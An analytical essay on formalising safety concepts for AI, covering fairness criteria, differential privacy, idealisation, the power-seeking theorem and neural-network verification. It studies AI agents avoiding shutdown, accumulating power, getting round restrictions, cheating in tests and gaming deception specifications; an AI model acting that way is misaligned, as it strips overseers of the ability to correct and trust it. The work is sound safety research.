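Strawson complained that exact concepts differ from everyday ones. The philosophers Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck argue that a useful formalisation has to differ, and that this puts it in a permanent bind. Their "paradox of adequate formalization" can be set out in three premises:

1. An adequate formalisation is faithful to its target. Otherwise it would not be a formalisation of that target, and people could not use it for the same purposes.
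2. An adequate formalisation reveals something about the target that people could not learn, or could learn only with difficulty, from the informal concept.
3. It can reveal something new only through some mismatch with the informal concept.

It follows that whatever makes a formalisation informative also makes it less faithful. This argument is related to the paradox of analysis, which C. H. Langford raised in 1942 about G. E. Moore's philosophy. A correct analysis of a concept must be identical to the concept, and an informative one must differ from it, so no analysis can be both correct and informative. Carnap avoids the paradox by denying that a good explication must be identical to the original concept. Dutilh Novaes and Reck accept this, but they think a weaker form of the paradox remains because even Carnap required some similarity.

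The third premise looks like the weak one. Dutilh Novaes and Reck use "mismatch" to mean a new capacity to produce knowledge, not directly a difference in meaning. But a definition could have that capacity and still agree with the informal concept in every case. Alan Turing's definition of computation seems to be an example. Nobody has found a function that it misclassifies, yet it allowed Turing to prove that no general procedure can solve certain problems. That would have been very hard with only the informal notion, because the proof has to cover every possible procedure.

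So faithfulness and fruitfulness conflict only in some cases. They conflict for vague concepts, because an exact definition needs a boundary that ordinary usage lacks. They also conflict when the part of a concept we can prove things about isn't the part evaluators care about most, which is common in safety.

### Simple formulas and expert judgment

Dutilh Novaes and Reck think the mismatch is often worth having, because a formula that leaves out most of what experts consider may do better than the experts. Their evidence comes from statistical prediction rules, which combine a few measurements into a forecast. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies comparing such rules with trained professionals. In a typical study, counsellors predicted first-year students' grades after a 45-minute interview, with access to school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal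 statement. The formula used only the school grades and one aptitude test, and was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors.

Dutilh Novaes and Reck report that in later research the rules did better than human judgment in about 60% of cases and equally well in the rest. One rule, which uses a personality test to classify psychiatric patients as neurotic or psychotic, is right 70% of the time, compared with 55 to 67% for experts. The economist Orley Ashenfelter predicts the later price of red Bordeaux from summer temperatures, rain at harvest and rain in the previous winter. His forecasts are more than 90% accurate, much better than those based on the prices of the young wines, which depend largely on tasters' opinions.

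Formulas have an advantage partly because people are inconsistent. Radiologists who judge on different days whether the same chest X-ray is normal or abnormal contradict themselves in 20% of cases, whereas a formula always gives the same output for the same input. A formula also leaves out irrelevant details that might sway a person. But these advantages depend on choosing the right few measurements, which statisticians do by fitting formulas to past outcomes and discarding those that predict badly.

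A formula for deception usually has no such outcome to fit. The students' eventual grades and the wine's eventual price did not depend on what the counsellors or tasters had said. (A psychiatric diagnosis is a less clear case, because clinicians make it.) If evaluators and a formula disagree about whether an agent deceived its user, there may be no later event that settles the matter. Grote and Huang (2026), in *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning*, observe that many tasks of the most advanced general-purpose models have no clear ground truth. When the evaluators' verdicts are the only thing to score a formula against, every disagreement counts as the formula's error, so the formula cannot score better than the evaluators.

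Some safety questions do have outcomes that can be checked. For example, it may become clear within days whether an agent's action destroyed data or cost somebody money. If researchers score cheating to predict misconduct elsewhere, they can wait to see which agents misbehave, and a crude count of edits to test files might well predict this better than an evaluator's impression. Consistency is useful even without an outcome, and evaluators can test their own by checking whether they give the same transcript the same verdict twice. The benefit is limited, though, because a formula can be consistently wrong, for example by always missing half-truths.

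Another difference is that prediction rules assume patterns in past data will persist. The weather in Bordeaux does not respond to Ashenfelter's formula, but if developers train a model against a specification of deception, the model may learn to satisfy the specification without becoming more honest. Grote and Huang mention this danger, known as Goodhart's law, in connection with simple statistical measures that displace a richer idea of justice.

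### The Church-Turing thesis and squeezing arguments

The most successful formal definition of an informal concept is probably that of computability. Informally, a function from numbers to numbers is computable if a step-by-step procedure gives its value for any input, with each step fully determined by a finite set of instructions. According to the Church-Turing thesis, these are exactly the functions that a Turing machine can compute. In the 1930s several people defined computability in quite different ways, and all their definitions turned out to cover the same functions.

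The thesis is about which functions are computable, not what "computable" means. Rescorla (2016), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts it but denies that Turing analysed the concept of computability. A Turing machine manipulates symbols, so one has to match symbols with numbers to say which function on numbers it computes. Rescorla argues that this matching must meet a condition that itself relies on the notion of computability, which makes the supposed analysis circular. The circularity matters little for a specification, which can give the right verdicts without capturing the concept's meaning. Safety specifications have a similar gap, however, because a formula about assertions cannot be applied to an agent until someone specifies which of its outputs count as assertions.

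Georg Kreisel gave a more direct argument that a formal definition can capture an informal concept. In a paper of 1967, which *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) identifies as the classic source, he considered logical validity for sentences of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". Let *Val* be the sentences that are valid in the informal sense, *D* those that one can derive in a standard proof system, and *V* those that are true in every set-theoretic model. The argument, now called a squeezing argument, has three steps:

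- Everything derivable is informally valid (*D* ⊆ *Val*), as anyone can confirm by examining the axioms and rules one at a time.
- Everything informally valid is true in every model (*Val* ⊆ *V*), because a model in which a sentence is false would be a counterexample to its validity.
- Everything true in every model is derivable (*V* ⊆ *D*), which is Gödel's completeness theorem.

Together they give

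$$D \subseteq Val \subseteq V \subseteq D$$

so the three sets are the same. The informal concept has been squeezed between two formal ones that coincide.

Only the last step is a theorem. Chow (2016), in the mailing-list post *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, stresses that anyone who draws a conclusion about the informal concept must first affirm some relationship between it and the precise sets. Squeezing still requires judgment, but only about two fairly simple claims. The logician Peter Smith defends an informal proof of the Church-Turing thesis along these lines in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010), and admits that his is a minority view. Urquhart (2001), in *The Church Thesis*, describes a related strategy, also discussed by Kreisel, of finding axioms that the informal notion clearly satisfies and proving that any notion satisfying them picks out the same things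 as the formal one.

Several conditions made these successes possible. Peter Smith points out in *Squeezing arguments* (2010) that some concepts have, or appear to have, perfectly determinate extensions even though people learn them from rough explanations and a few examples. Competent people also agree on a formal sufficient condition and a formal necessary condition, and a theorem shows that anything meeting the necessary condition also meets the sufficient one. Finally, the subject matter is itself mathematical, so nobody has to ask whether a model of the world leaves out something that matters.

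Safety concepts mostly fail these conditions. Their vagueness alone rules out a complete squeeze, because a concept whose two bounds coincide has no borderline cases. Because they also have open texture, even a bound everyone accepts today may fail in a case nobody has imagined.

A partial squeeze may still be useful. Suppose evaluators agree that an agent's access to an account is unauthorised whenever the owner has forbidden it and nobody entitled to overrule the owner has done so. Call these cases *S*. Suppose they also agree that access is never unauthorised when a written permission from the owner covers it, and let *T* be all access without such a permission. If *U* is unauthorised access, then

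$$S \subseteq U \subseteq T$$

No theorem will make *S* and *T* equal. For example, reading a public web page is in *T*, but hardly anyone would call it unauthorised. A proof that an agent never does anything in *T* would still show that it never gains unauthorised access, because the guarantee only requires that *T* contain *S*. The drawback is that *T* produces false alarms, such as counting the web page visit as a violation.

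The outer bound still depends on the evaluators' agreement, which may be mistaken. If an agent lies to an owner to obtain written permission, its access is outside *T*, though most evaluators would probably call it unauthorised. The formaliser would then have to amend the bound, for instance by excluding permission obtained by deceit, which would require defining deceit as well.

### Incompatible definitions of fairness

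The various definitions of computability turned out to be equivalent. Researchers also proposed many statistical criteria for a fair prediction model, but some of these are incompatible with each other.

Suppose a bank uses a model to flag loan applicants who are predicted to default. Precision is the share of flagged applicants who would default. The true-positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the model flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of reliable applicants whom it flags. One criterion, predictive parity, requires equal precision in each group of applicants. Another, equalized odds, requires each group to have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate.

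Let *p* be the share of a group who would default (its base rate), *t* the true-positive rate and *v* the precision. The correctly flagged defaulters make up *pt* of the group. They are a fraction *v* of everyone flagged, so the model flags *pt*/*v* of the group in all, and *pt*(1−*v*)/*v* wrongly. Dividing this by the share of reliable applicants, 1−*p*, gives the false-positive rate:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot t$$

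Now let precision and the true-positive rate both be 0.8 in two groups with base rates of 50% and 20%. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the numbers are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Reliable applicants flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Reliable applicants in all | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A reliable applicant in group A is four times as likely to be rejected as one in group B. The bank could lower the false-positive rate in group A, but then precision or the true-positive rate would no longer be equal across the groups. By the formula, all three rates can be equal when base rates differ only if the model flags no reliable applicants or catches no defaulters. Grote and Huang cite impossibility theorems by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) and by Chouldechova (2017), which prove that such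 criteria are incompatible.

Each criterion is based on a reasonable complaint. Reliable applicants in group A can object that they bear more of the model's mistakes. If the bank gave up equal precision to equalise those mistakes, people could object that a flag meant different things for different groups. The arithmetic supports the conclusion that the demands people make in the name of fairness conflict in some circumstances, so whoever chooses a formula has to favour one of them. It doesn't support the stronger conclusion, which some have drawn, that algorithmic fairness is an inconsistent notion. Beigang (2023), whom Grote and Huang discuss, tried to avoid the choice. He asked what motivated equalized odds and predictive parity, modified both while trying to keep their appeal, and proved that a model can satisfy the modified versions together. The proof doesn't establish whether the modified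 versions are similar enough to the originals to capture the same complaints.

The same arithmetic applies to monitors that look for misconduct by AI agents. In Gray Swan's tests, Grok 4.7 cheated far more often than Gemini 4 Neon. At the cheating rates in those tests, a monitor with 0.8 precision and a 0.8 true-positive rate on both models would wrongly flag about 21% of Grok's honest runs but 1.7% of Gemini's. A specification that requires a monitor to be "equally reliable" for every model must therefore state which rate should be equal.

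### Concepts that have to be measured

Machine-learning researchers can adopt a revised concept only if they can put it into practice, which usually means measuring it. Grote and Huang call this operationalisation, and argue that it limits which revisions are worth proposing. They also argue that a concept can serve several purposes in machine learning, such as unifying research, explaining results, guiding the choice of a model and supporting regulation. A revision that helps with one purpose may hinder another.

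"Interpretability", for example, is supposed to help people decide which models are acceptable for a purpose such as criminal sentencing. Maya Krishnan argues that the word covers too many different things to do this, and proposes replacing it with the specific properties people need, such as a model revealing how uncertain its prediction is. A formaliser could treat some safety words the same way. "The agent does not seek power" could be replaced with separate requirements on the agent's permissions, its spending and its ability to copy itself, each of which someone can check. But if regulators or the public want to know about power-seeking in general, somebody still has to argue that an agent meeting all these requirements does not seek power.

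Researchers may also have to weaken a concept to measure it. Some critics of the usual fairness criteria want models to be fair to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, such as black women, and not just to black people and to women separately. But the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 groups, so a sample of 10,000 people has fewer than ten in each on average, too few for most statistical tests. Some methods relax the standard for small groups, which are often the ones most in need of protection. Grote and Huang report that Himmelreich and colleagues instead propose a test that requires a minimum standard of treatment for every group. This test works better with small samples, but a model can pass it while treating groups very differently.

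Grote and Huang's main success story is differential privacy. Suppose a procedure *M* publishes statistics from a database after adding some random noise. It is differentially private if, for any two databases *X* and *X′* that differ in one person's data, and for any set *R* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(X)\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X')\in R]+\delta$$

Under differential privacy, when δ is 0 and ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. This guarantee holds in the worst case and can be proved mathematically. Companies and governments increasingly use differential privacy, partly because ε and δ give them a common vocabulary for negotiating how much protection people should have.

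The definition owes much of this success to covering only part of what people mean by privacy. A differentially private study might find that smokers are prone to some disease, and an insurer might then raise the premium of a smoker who took part. He may feel that the study exposed something private about him, but the researchers kept their promise, because they would almost certainly have reached the same finding without his data.

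## Choosing what the formal model leaves out

The definition of differential privacy leaves out much of what people mean by privacy, but it doesn't misrepresent what it leaves out. Philosophers of science call this kind of omission abstraction. A model of a falling ball that leaves out the ball's colour is also an abstraction. If the model treats the ball as falling through a vacuum, even though everyone knows there is air in the room, it is an idealisation, because it contains a deliberate falsehood. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealisation as "the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories".

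In a safety proof, an abstraction can easily turn into an idealisation. A specification that omits an agent's tone of voice can't be used to judge tone, which is harmless if nobody needs it for that. But if the model omits other users, a proof about everything that can happen to an agent's files in effect assumes that no other user will touch them.

### Whether idealisations must be removed

In 1985 Ernan McMullin described what he called Galilean idealisation, in which scientists simplify a problem until they can solve it and later put the complications back. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, treats molecules as if they took up no room and exerted no forces on one another. The van der Waals equation corrects both falsehoods:

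$$\left(P+\frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V-nb)=nRT$$

*P*, *V* and *T* are the pressure, volume and temperature of the gas, *n* is its amount and *R* is a constant. The number *a* measures the attraction between molecules and *b* measures their size. Setting both to zero gives back the ideal law. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) points out that the comparison also shows that the ideal law is safe to use at low pressure and high temperature.

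Weisberg counts Galilean idealisation as one of three kinds. In minimalist idealisation, scientists keep only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon, and may never want to add the others back. In multiple-models idealisation, scientists such as weather forecasters build several models that contradict one another because no single model serves every purpose. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) argue in *Idealization* that each kind has its own justification. An author who simplified to make a proof possible should therefore give readers a better model when one becomes available, while an author who claims to have kept everything that matters should give evidence for that now.

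Some philosophers deny that idealisations have to be removed. Nancy Cartwright argued in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) that the fundamental laws explain a great deal without being strictly true of real objects, so a good explanation is not evidence that its assumptions are true. Angela Potochnik calls idealisations "rampant and unchecked" and thinks some are permanent, because scientists often don't aim to remove them. Wayne argues in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization* that idealisations can help to explain things even when they are not of the harmless, Galilean sort.

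Luo and Chua agree that nobody has a complete description of the world to replace a model with. But they think scientists can check a model against a somewhat more realistic one, and that how close the two must be depends on the purpose. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how arms and legs swing in walking, but not for studying facial expressions. This seems the right standard for safety. Cartwright and Wayne are defending explanations, and a false model may well help researchers understand why agents misbehave. But a developer who offers a guarantee needs the result to hold for the real agent, so an idealisation can stay in the model permanently only if somebody has checked it against a more realistic model.

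One can check the assumption by relaxing it, as van der Waals did, and seeing how much the answer changes. If that is too hard, one can vary the assumptions and see whether the result still holds. Physicists first derived singularities inside black holes from models with perfect symmetry, and many suspected that the singularities were a product of that assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities occur under quite general conditions, without the symmetry.

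It also helps to ask whether the conclusion depends on the model's false assumptions. The philosopher John Earman holds that no effect counts as genuine if it disappears when the idealisations are removed. This principle can be difficult to apply, because the false assumptions may be too entangled to remove one at a time. Rice discusses such cases in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*.

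### The power-seeking theorem

Many researchers expect capable AI agents to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Nick Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of it into a theorem.

They model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function *R* gives every state a number. A policy tells the agent what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ*ᵗ* for some discount rate γ between 0 and 1. Let *V\*ᵣ*(*s*,γ) be the total that an optimal policy collects from state *s* under *R*. The power of a state is then

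$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

where the average runs over some probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In words, a state has high POWER if an agent that starts there can do well at many different goals.

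A simplified version of Turner and colleagues' example shows how this works. An agent can switch itself off permanently or enter a room with two corners, A and B. In the room, it can stay where it is or cross to the other corner at every step. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off receives the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average, so the POWER of "off" is 1/2. An agent in corner A can settle in whichever corner has the higher reward. The higher of two such numbers is 2/3 on average, so the POWER of A is 2/3.

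The theorem concerns what "most" reward functions favour, and Turner and colleagues define "most" by rearranging rewards among states. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be distributed among "off", A and B in six ways. A very patient agent, which cares only about its long-run average reward, goes wherever the 10 is. In two cases it switches itself off, and in the other four it goes into the room. With 99 corners instead of two, it would switch itself off in only 1% of cases.

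Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise average reward. If the agent could settle somewhere other than a given dead end, then for any initial rewards, the rearrangements of those rewards that favour ending up in the dead end never outnumber those that favour ending up elsewhere. Shutdown is usually a dead end in such models, so Turner and colleagues conclude that these agents tend to avoid it.

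The theorem is not a tautology, although Dmitri Gallow has warned that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which one route leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER 2/3. The route to the state with less POWER is still optimal with probability 2/3, because for most goals the detour through the other state isn't worth making.

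### How the assumptions hold up

The theorem assumes that the agent fully observes a finite environment and acts optimally in it, and it gives every rearrangement of rewards equal weight. Real agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) relaxes the optimality assumption. In its example, Pac-Man can die at once to a ghost or survive to eat a cherry or an apple. A decision procedure is retargetable if, whenever its settings lead it to the ghost, some fixed swap of those settings would lead it to a fruit instead. Most settings of such a procedure favour survival, so the tendency to stay alive largely persists without optimality. An agent that chooses among the three outcomes at random is retargetable, while one that always runs into the ghost, whatever its settings, is not.

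The measure of power does less well. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one branch gives easy access to two outcomes. The other gives access to three, but two of them each require picking one particular action out of 10^(10^10). POWER ranks the second branch higher because an optimal agent would pick correctly. An agent that has to learn by trial and error will in practice find only one outcome there, so it has more control on the first branch. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER relative to the policies an agent can actually find.

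Another objection is that developers don't choose rewards at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume instead that an agent learns some goal consistent with its behaviour in training. An agent trained on a video game in which the coin always lies at the end of the level may have learned to want either the coin or the end of the level. Training also leaves open how much the agent values states it has never visited. Krakovna and Kramar consider a patient agent that meets a shutdown option in a new situation, where it could instead reach *n* states and keep returning to them. They prove that it avoids shutdown under at least *n*/(*n*+1) of the goals that training left open, or 90% if *n* is nine. But they still assume that training picks one of these goals at random, and they also assume that the agent can't get back from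 the new situation to any state it knew in training.

That assumption matters most when predicting what real agents will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) gives his own values as 1 for helping an old lady across the street and −100 for robbing her. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a robber, but this doesn't show that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

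Thorstad also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has five states in the example above, the agent has seven places to settle, and the highest reward falls in Dreamland in five-sevenths of the rearrangements. By the reasoning that predicted shutdown avoidance, most agents should now settle in Dreamland. If they would, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But a sophisticated agent might treat Dreamland much like being off, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict whether it would avoid shutdown.

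Whether the world outside offers more states than Dreamland depends on how finely the modeller divides each of them. The prediction seems to fail Earman's test, since redescribing what it means to be off can reverse it. This doesn't affect the theorem itself, which only counts rearrangements. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The theorem does support the more modest conclusion that a designer shouldn't assume an agent will accept shutdown merely because nobody gave it a reason to resist.

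*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a more general model in which an agent may have any preferences over final outcomes. It defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one situation offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated preferences is more likely to choose it. But many situations can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. A second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest at about 8% each. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten prefers the first option, because it guarantees success and the second gives only a 92% chance. An agent that wants just one of the ten prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead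 of 11%. Predicting which option random agents tend to choose therefore requires knowing more about their goals.

Tarsney finds the idea more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about nearly anything makes almost any goal easier to achieve. Gallow is more sceptical. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he argues that random desires only bias an agent towards particular choices and don't guarantee them. In Thorstad's summary, Gallow also points out that disempowering humans might close off some of an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

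### Formal power and what evaluators mean

Evaluators who score power-seeking look for gains in influence or control, and some count only unauthorised ones. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) is concerned with misaligned systems that gain "control of key levers of power". The definition of POWER leaves out both permission and other people. An agent probably increases its POWER when its administrator grants its request for disk space, or when it installs a tool on its user's instructions. Turner and colleagues suggest that an optimal agent in a room with a vase would tend not to break it straight away, because breaking it would reduce the agent's options. No evaluator would call this power-seeking. A specification that forbade every increase in POWER would wrongly flag much of an agent's useful work.

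It would also produce false passes. Suppose an agent locks an administrator out of an account that the administrator could never have used to interfere with it. The agent's options are the same as before, so its POWER hasn't changed, but an evaluator would object. Tarsney gives a case in which people have power without taking it from anyone. Several friends order a pizza, and all are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza.

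Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone. Thorstad presses this point with the example of an agent that puts itself in the best position to save the whales. The agent is seeking power in the formal sense, but it doesn't follow that it would disempower humanity to save them. In Carnap's terms, POWER is exact and has been fruitful, but it isn't similar enough to the evaluators' concept to replace it.

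### "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law"

The power-seeking theorem gives a worrying result in a very simple model. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) suspect that simple models can't give such a result for human extinction. They define Extinction-level Goodhart's Law as the hypothesis that almost any goal people might specify for an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI pursued it far enough. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but ask what a model must contain to test it.

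They explain the method with an example about a rocket. Bob tells Alice that her rocket will miss the Moon, because it points at where the Moon is now and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model can be inaccurate in many ways and still help evaluate Bob's argument, but it has to include the Moon's motion.

The argument they examine for extinction has four steps. People can't completely specify what they value. An agent with a misspecified goal has a reason to take its surroundings apart for resources. Humans need those surroundings to survive. And a sufficiently powerful agent can get round any restrictions. Each step requires something of the model:

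- Concepts such as "human" and "harm" can't be basic elements of it. If the agent has two actions labelled "help" and "harm", the problem of specifying harm has disappeared.
- The agent must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The agent needs at least one way round its restrictions. It might act through other agents or copy itself, the restrictions might be physical parts of the environment, or the environment might work in ways its designer didn't know about.

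The modeller must also have tried to make the model reasonably accurate. For a rigorous analysis, outstanding experts must be able to find near-optimal strategies in the model and prove that they are near-optimal. Some variants of poker meet this condition, but the real world doesn't. Since each feature makes a model more complex, Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might not be able to detect the risk, if it is real.

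A related series of posts, *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, conjectures that the law fails in environments that are easy to formalise, even if it holds in the real world. One of its examples is a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which an AI divides limited resources among several attributes of the world. If the AI's goal omits an attribute that people care about, the AI takes all the resources away from that attribute. Inside the model, this is easy to prevent by telling the AI to maximise whichever attribute is lowest. Whoever writes the goal can use the list of attributes that the modellers had to make to build the model, but nobody has such a list for the real world.

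This point about that model seems sound, and it limits what either side can conclude. If the available models couldn't have shown that AI is dangerous, the lack of a proof that it is dangerous is weak evidence of safety. For the same reason, a proof that an agent is safe in such a model is weak evidence about whether people can specify their values outside it.

The general conclusion is less secure, because Kovarik and colleagues don't prove that a model with all the necessary features must be too complex to analyse, and the conjecture is also unproven. The best reply, which they allow for themselves, is to study the steps separately in simpler models. The power-seeking theorem, for example, addresses the agent's incentives without representing humans. For misspecified goals, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) cites mathematical results showing that strong optimisation can turn a gap between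 a developer's intent and a model's behaviour into significant failures. Researchers can also run experiments in richer environments that nobody can solve exactly. But studying the steps separately could miss dangers that arise only when they interact, for example if an agent can get round its restrictions only after it has gathered enough resources.

A guarantee may not require finding the agent's best strategy, because a proof can cover every strategy at once. For example, if a computer has no connection to the outside world, no agent can send data over one, however clever it is. The hard part is establishing that there is no connection, as the misconfigured cybersecurity exercises of 2026 showed.

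### Assumptions to declare

Krakovna and Kramar end their paper with a list of their simplifying assumptions, such as finitely many states and a learned goal chosen at random, and ask other researchers to relax them. The author of a safety specification should publish a similar list, covering at least the following:

- Which situations the model treats as a single state. Dividing "off" into five states was enough to reverse the prediction about shutdown.
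- What the agent can observe and do, including whether it can copy itself, acquire new tools or tamper with whatever restrains it.
- Which other people and agents the model includes, and whether they react to what the agent does.
- How competent the agent is. A proof about optimal agents may not cover a clumsy one, which can do damage that an optimal agent would avoid.
- Where any probabilities come from, and what "most" means in a claim about most goals or most situations.
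- How long the guarantee lasts, and how far ahead the agent plans.
- For each assumption, whether the author knows it to be false, whether the result survives without it, and whether its failure would lead to false passes or only to false alarms.

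## Specifying properties of neural networks

The power-seeking theorem is about a simplified agent, but a trained neural network is already a mathematical function, so people can prove things about the network itself. They still have to state mathematically what they want to prove, and often nobody can do that for the obvious requirement. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a classifier for pictures of animals. It should label a dog as a dog, but it is extremely hard to define mathematically which pictures show dogs, and anyone who could do so probably wouldn't need the network.

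### Conditions on inputs and outputs

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, into another, such as a score for each possible label. It does this in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. In many networks, it then replaces a negative total with zero, a step called ReLU.

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, give the standard form of a verification problem for a network *N*:

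$$\exists x:\; P(x)\wedge Q(N(x))$$

*P* is a condition on the input, and *Q* describes the unwanted outputs. A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input that meets *P* and produces an output described by *Q*. If the verifier can show that none exists, it has proved that the network behaves as required on every input that meets *P*, even though there are usually infinitely many such inputs.

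The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs and five output scores, and the advice with the lowest score wins. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties that these networks ought to have. According to one of them, if another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards one's own, the network must not advise "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed. In symbols:

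$$\left.\begin{array}{l}1500\le\rho\le1800\\ -0.06\le\theta\le0.06\\ \psi\ge3.10\\ v_{\text{own}}\ge980,\; v_{\text{int}}\ge960\end{array}\right\}\;\Rightarrow\; y_{\text{clear}}>\min(y_{\text{turns}})$$

Here ρ is the distance between the aircraft in feet, θ is the direction to the other aircraft, and ψ is that aircraft's heading. Both angles are in radians relative to one's own heading, so 3.10 is almost exactly opposite. The speeds are in feet per second, and *y*<sub>turns</sub> is the scores of the four possible turns.

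The meaning of these inputs is undisputed because each is a physical quantity that engineers could measure long before anyone trained the networks. Corsi and colleagues rely on this in robotics, where people can state a safety requirement directly in terms of readings such as the distance to an obstacle.

Even so, the property is much weaker than "the aircraft don't collide". It accepts any of the four turns, including one that is too gentle. It also applies very late. The aircraft are approaching each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so if they are at the same altitude they will meet in less than a second. Proving that they miss each other would require a model of how aircraft move and how quickly they respond to advice.

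Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) point out in *The CAISAR Platform* that developers commonly rescale a network's inputs in separate code that the specification doesn't mention. If the specification is in feet and the network expects rescaled numbers, a proof may be about inputs the network never receives. Most verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, while the network computes with rounded ones.

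### Local robustness

For pictures and text, researchers mostly verify local robustness, which requires that small changes to a given input leave the answer alone. If *f*(*x*) is the network's label for an input *x*, and ε is the size of change to allow, then *f* is locally robust at *x* when

$$\forall x':\;\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\; f(x')=f(x)$$

The distance ‖*x* − *x′*‖ is usually the largest change in any single number, such as the brightness of one pixel.

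Bollig describes a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output:

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\text{ReLU}(x_2),\quad h_3=\text{ReLU}(-x_2),\quad y=h_1+h_2-h_3$$

The output *y* is always the larger of the two inputs. Suppose the inputs are readings from two temperature sensors on a machine, and a switch cuts the power when *y* is greater than 1. At readings of 2 and 1, *y* is 2 and the power goes off. To check whether it would still go off if each reading were wrong by up to ε, one can calculate the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity in turn, which are called interval bounds.

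| | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1.7 to 2.3 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| *x*₂ | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| *h*₁ | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| *h*₂ | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| *h*₃ | 0 | 0 |
| *y* | 1.1 to 2.9 | 0.8 to 3.2 |

With ε at 0.3, *y* can't fall below 1.1, which proves that the power always goes off. With ε at 0.4, the lower bound is 0.8, so the proof fails. The power still always goes off, because the larger reading is at least 1.6. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest *h*₁, which needs *x*₂ to be 1.4, with the smallest *h*₂, which needs *x*₂ to be 0.6.

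Splitting the problem into two cases at *x*₂ = 1 fixes this. If *x*₂ lies between 0.6 and 1, *y* is at least 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. If it lies between 1 and 1.4, *y* is at least 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. The network is therefore robust at ε = 0.4. The first real failure occurs at ε = 1, where readings of 1 and 0 give *y* = 1 and the power stays on.

The best verifiers combine bounds with splitting in much this way. For ReLU networks, splitting can in principle always settle the question. Each neuron either outputs zero or passes its total on unchanged, and once we fix which neurons do which, the network is linear. But 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case.

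### Changes that don't matter to a person

Informally, a network is robust if changes that wouldn't matter to a person don't change its answer. The formula replaces "wouldn't matter" with a fixed distance, often between 1/255 and 8/255 of the full range of brightness. Brightening a photograph by 20 levels out of 255 exceeds all of these distances, though a person may hardly notice the difference. The test could therefore give a false pass to a network that mislabels the brighter photograph.

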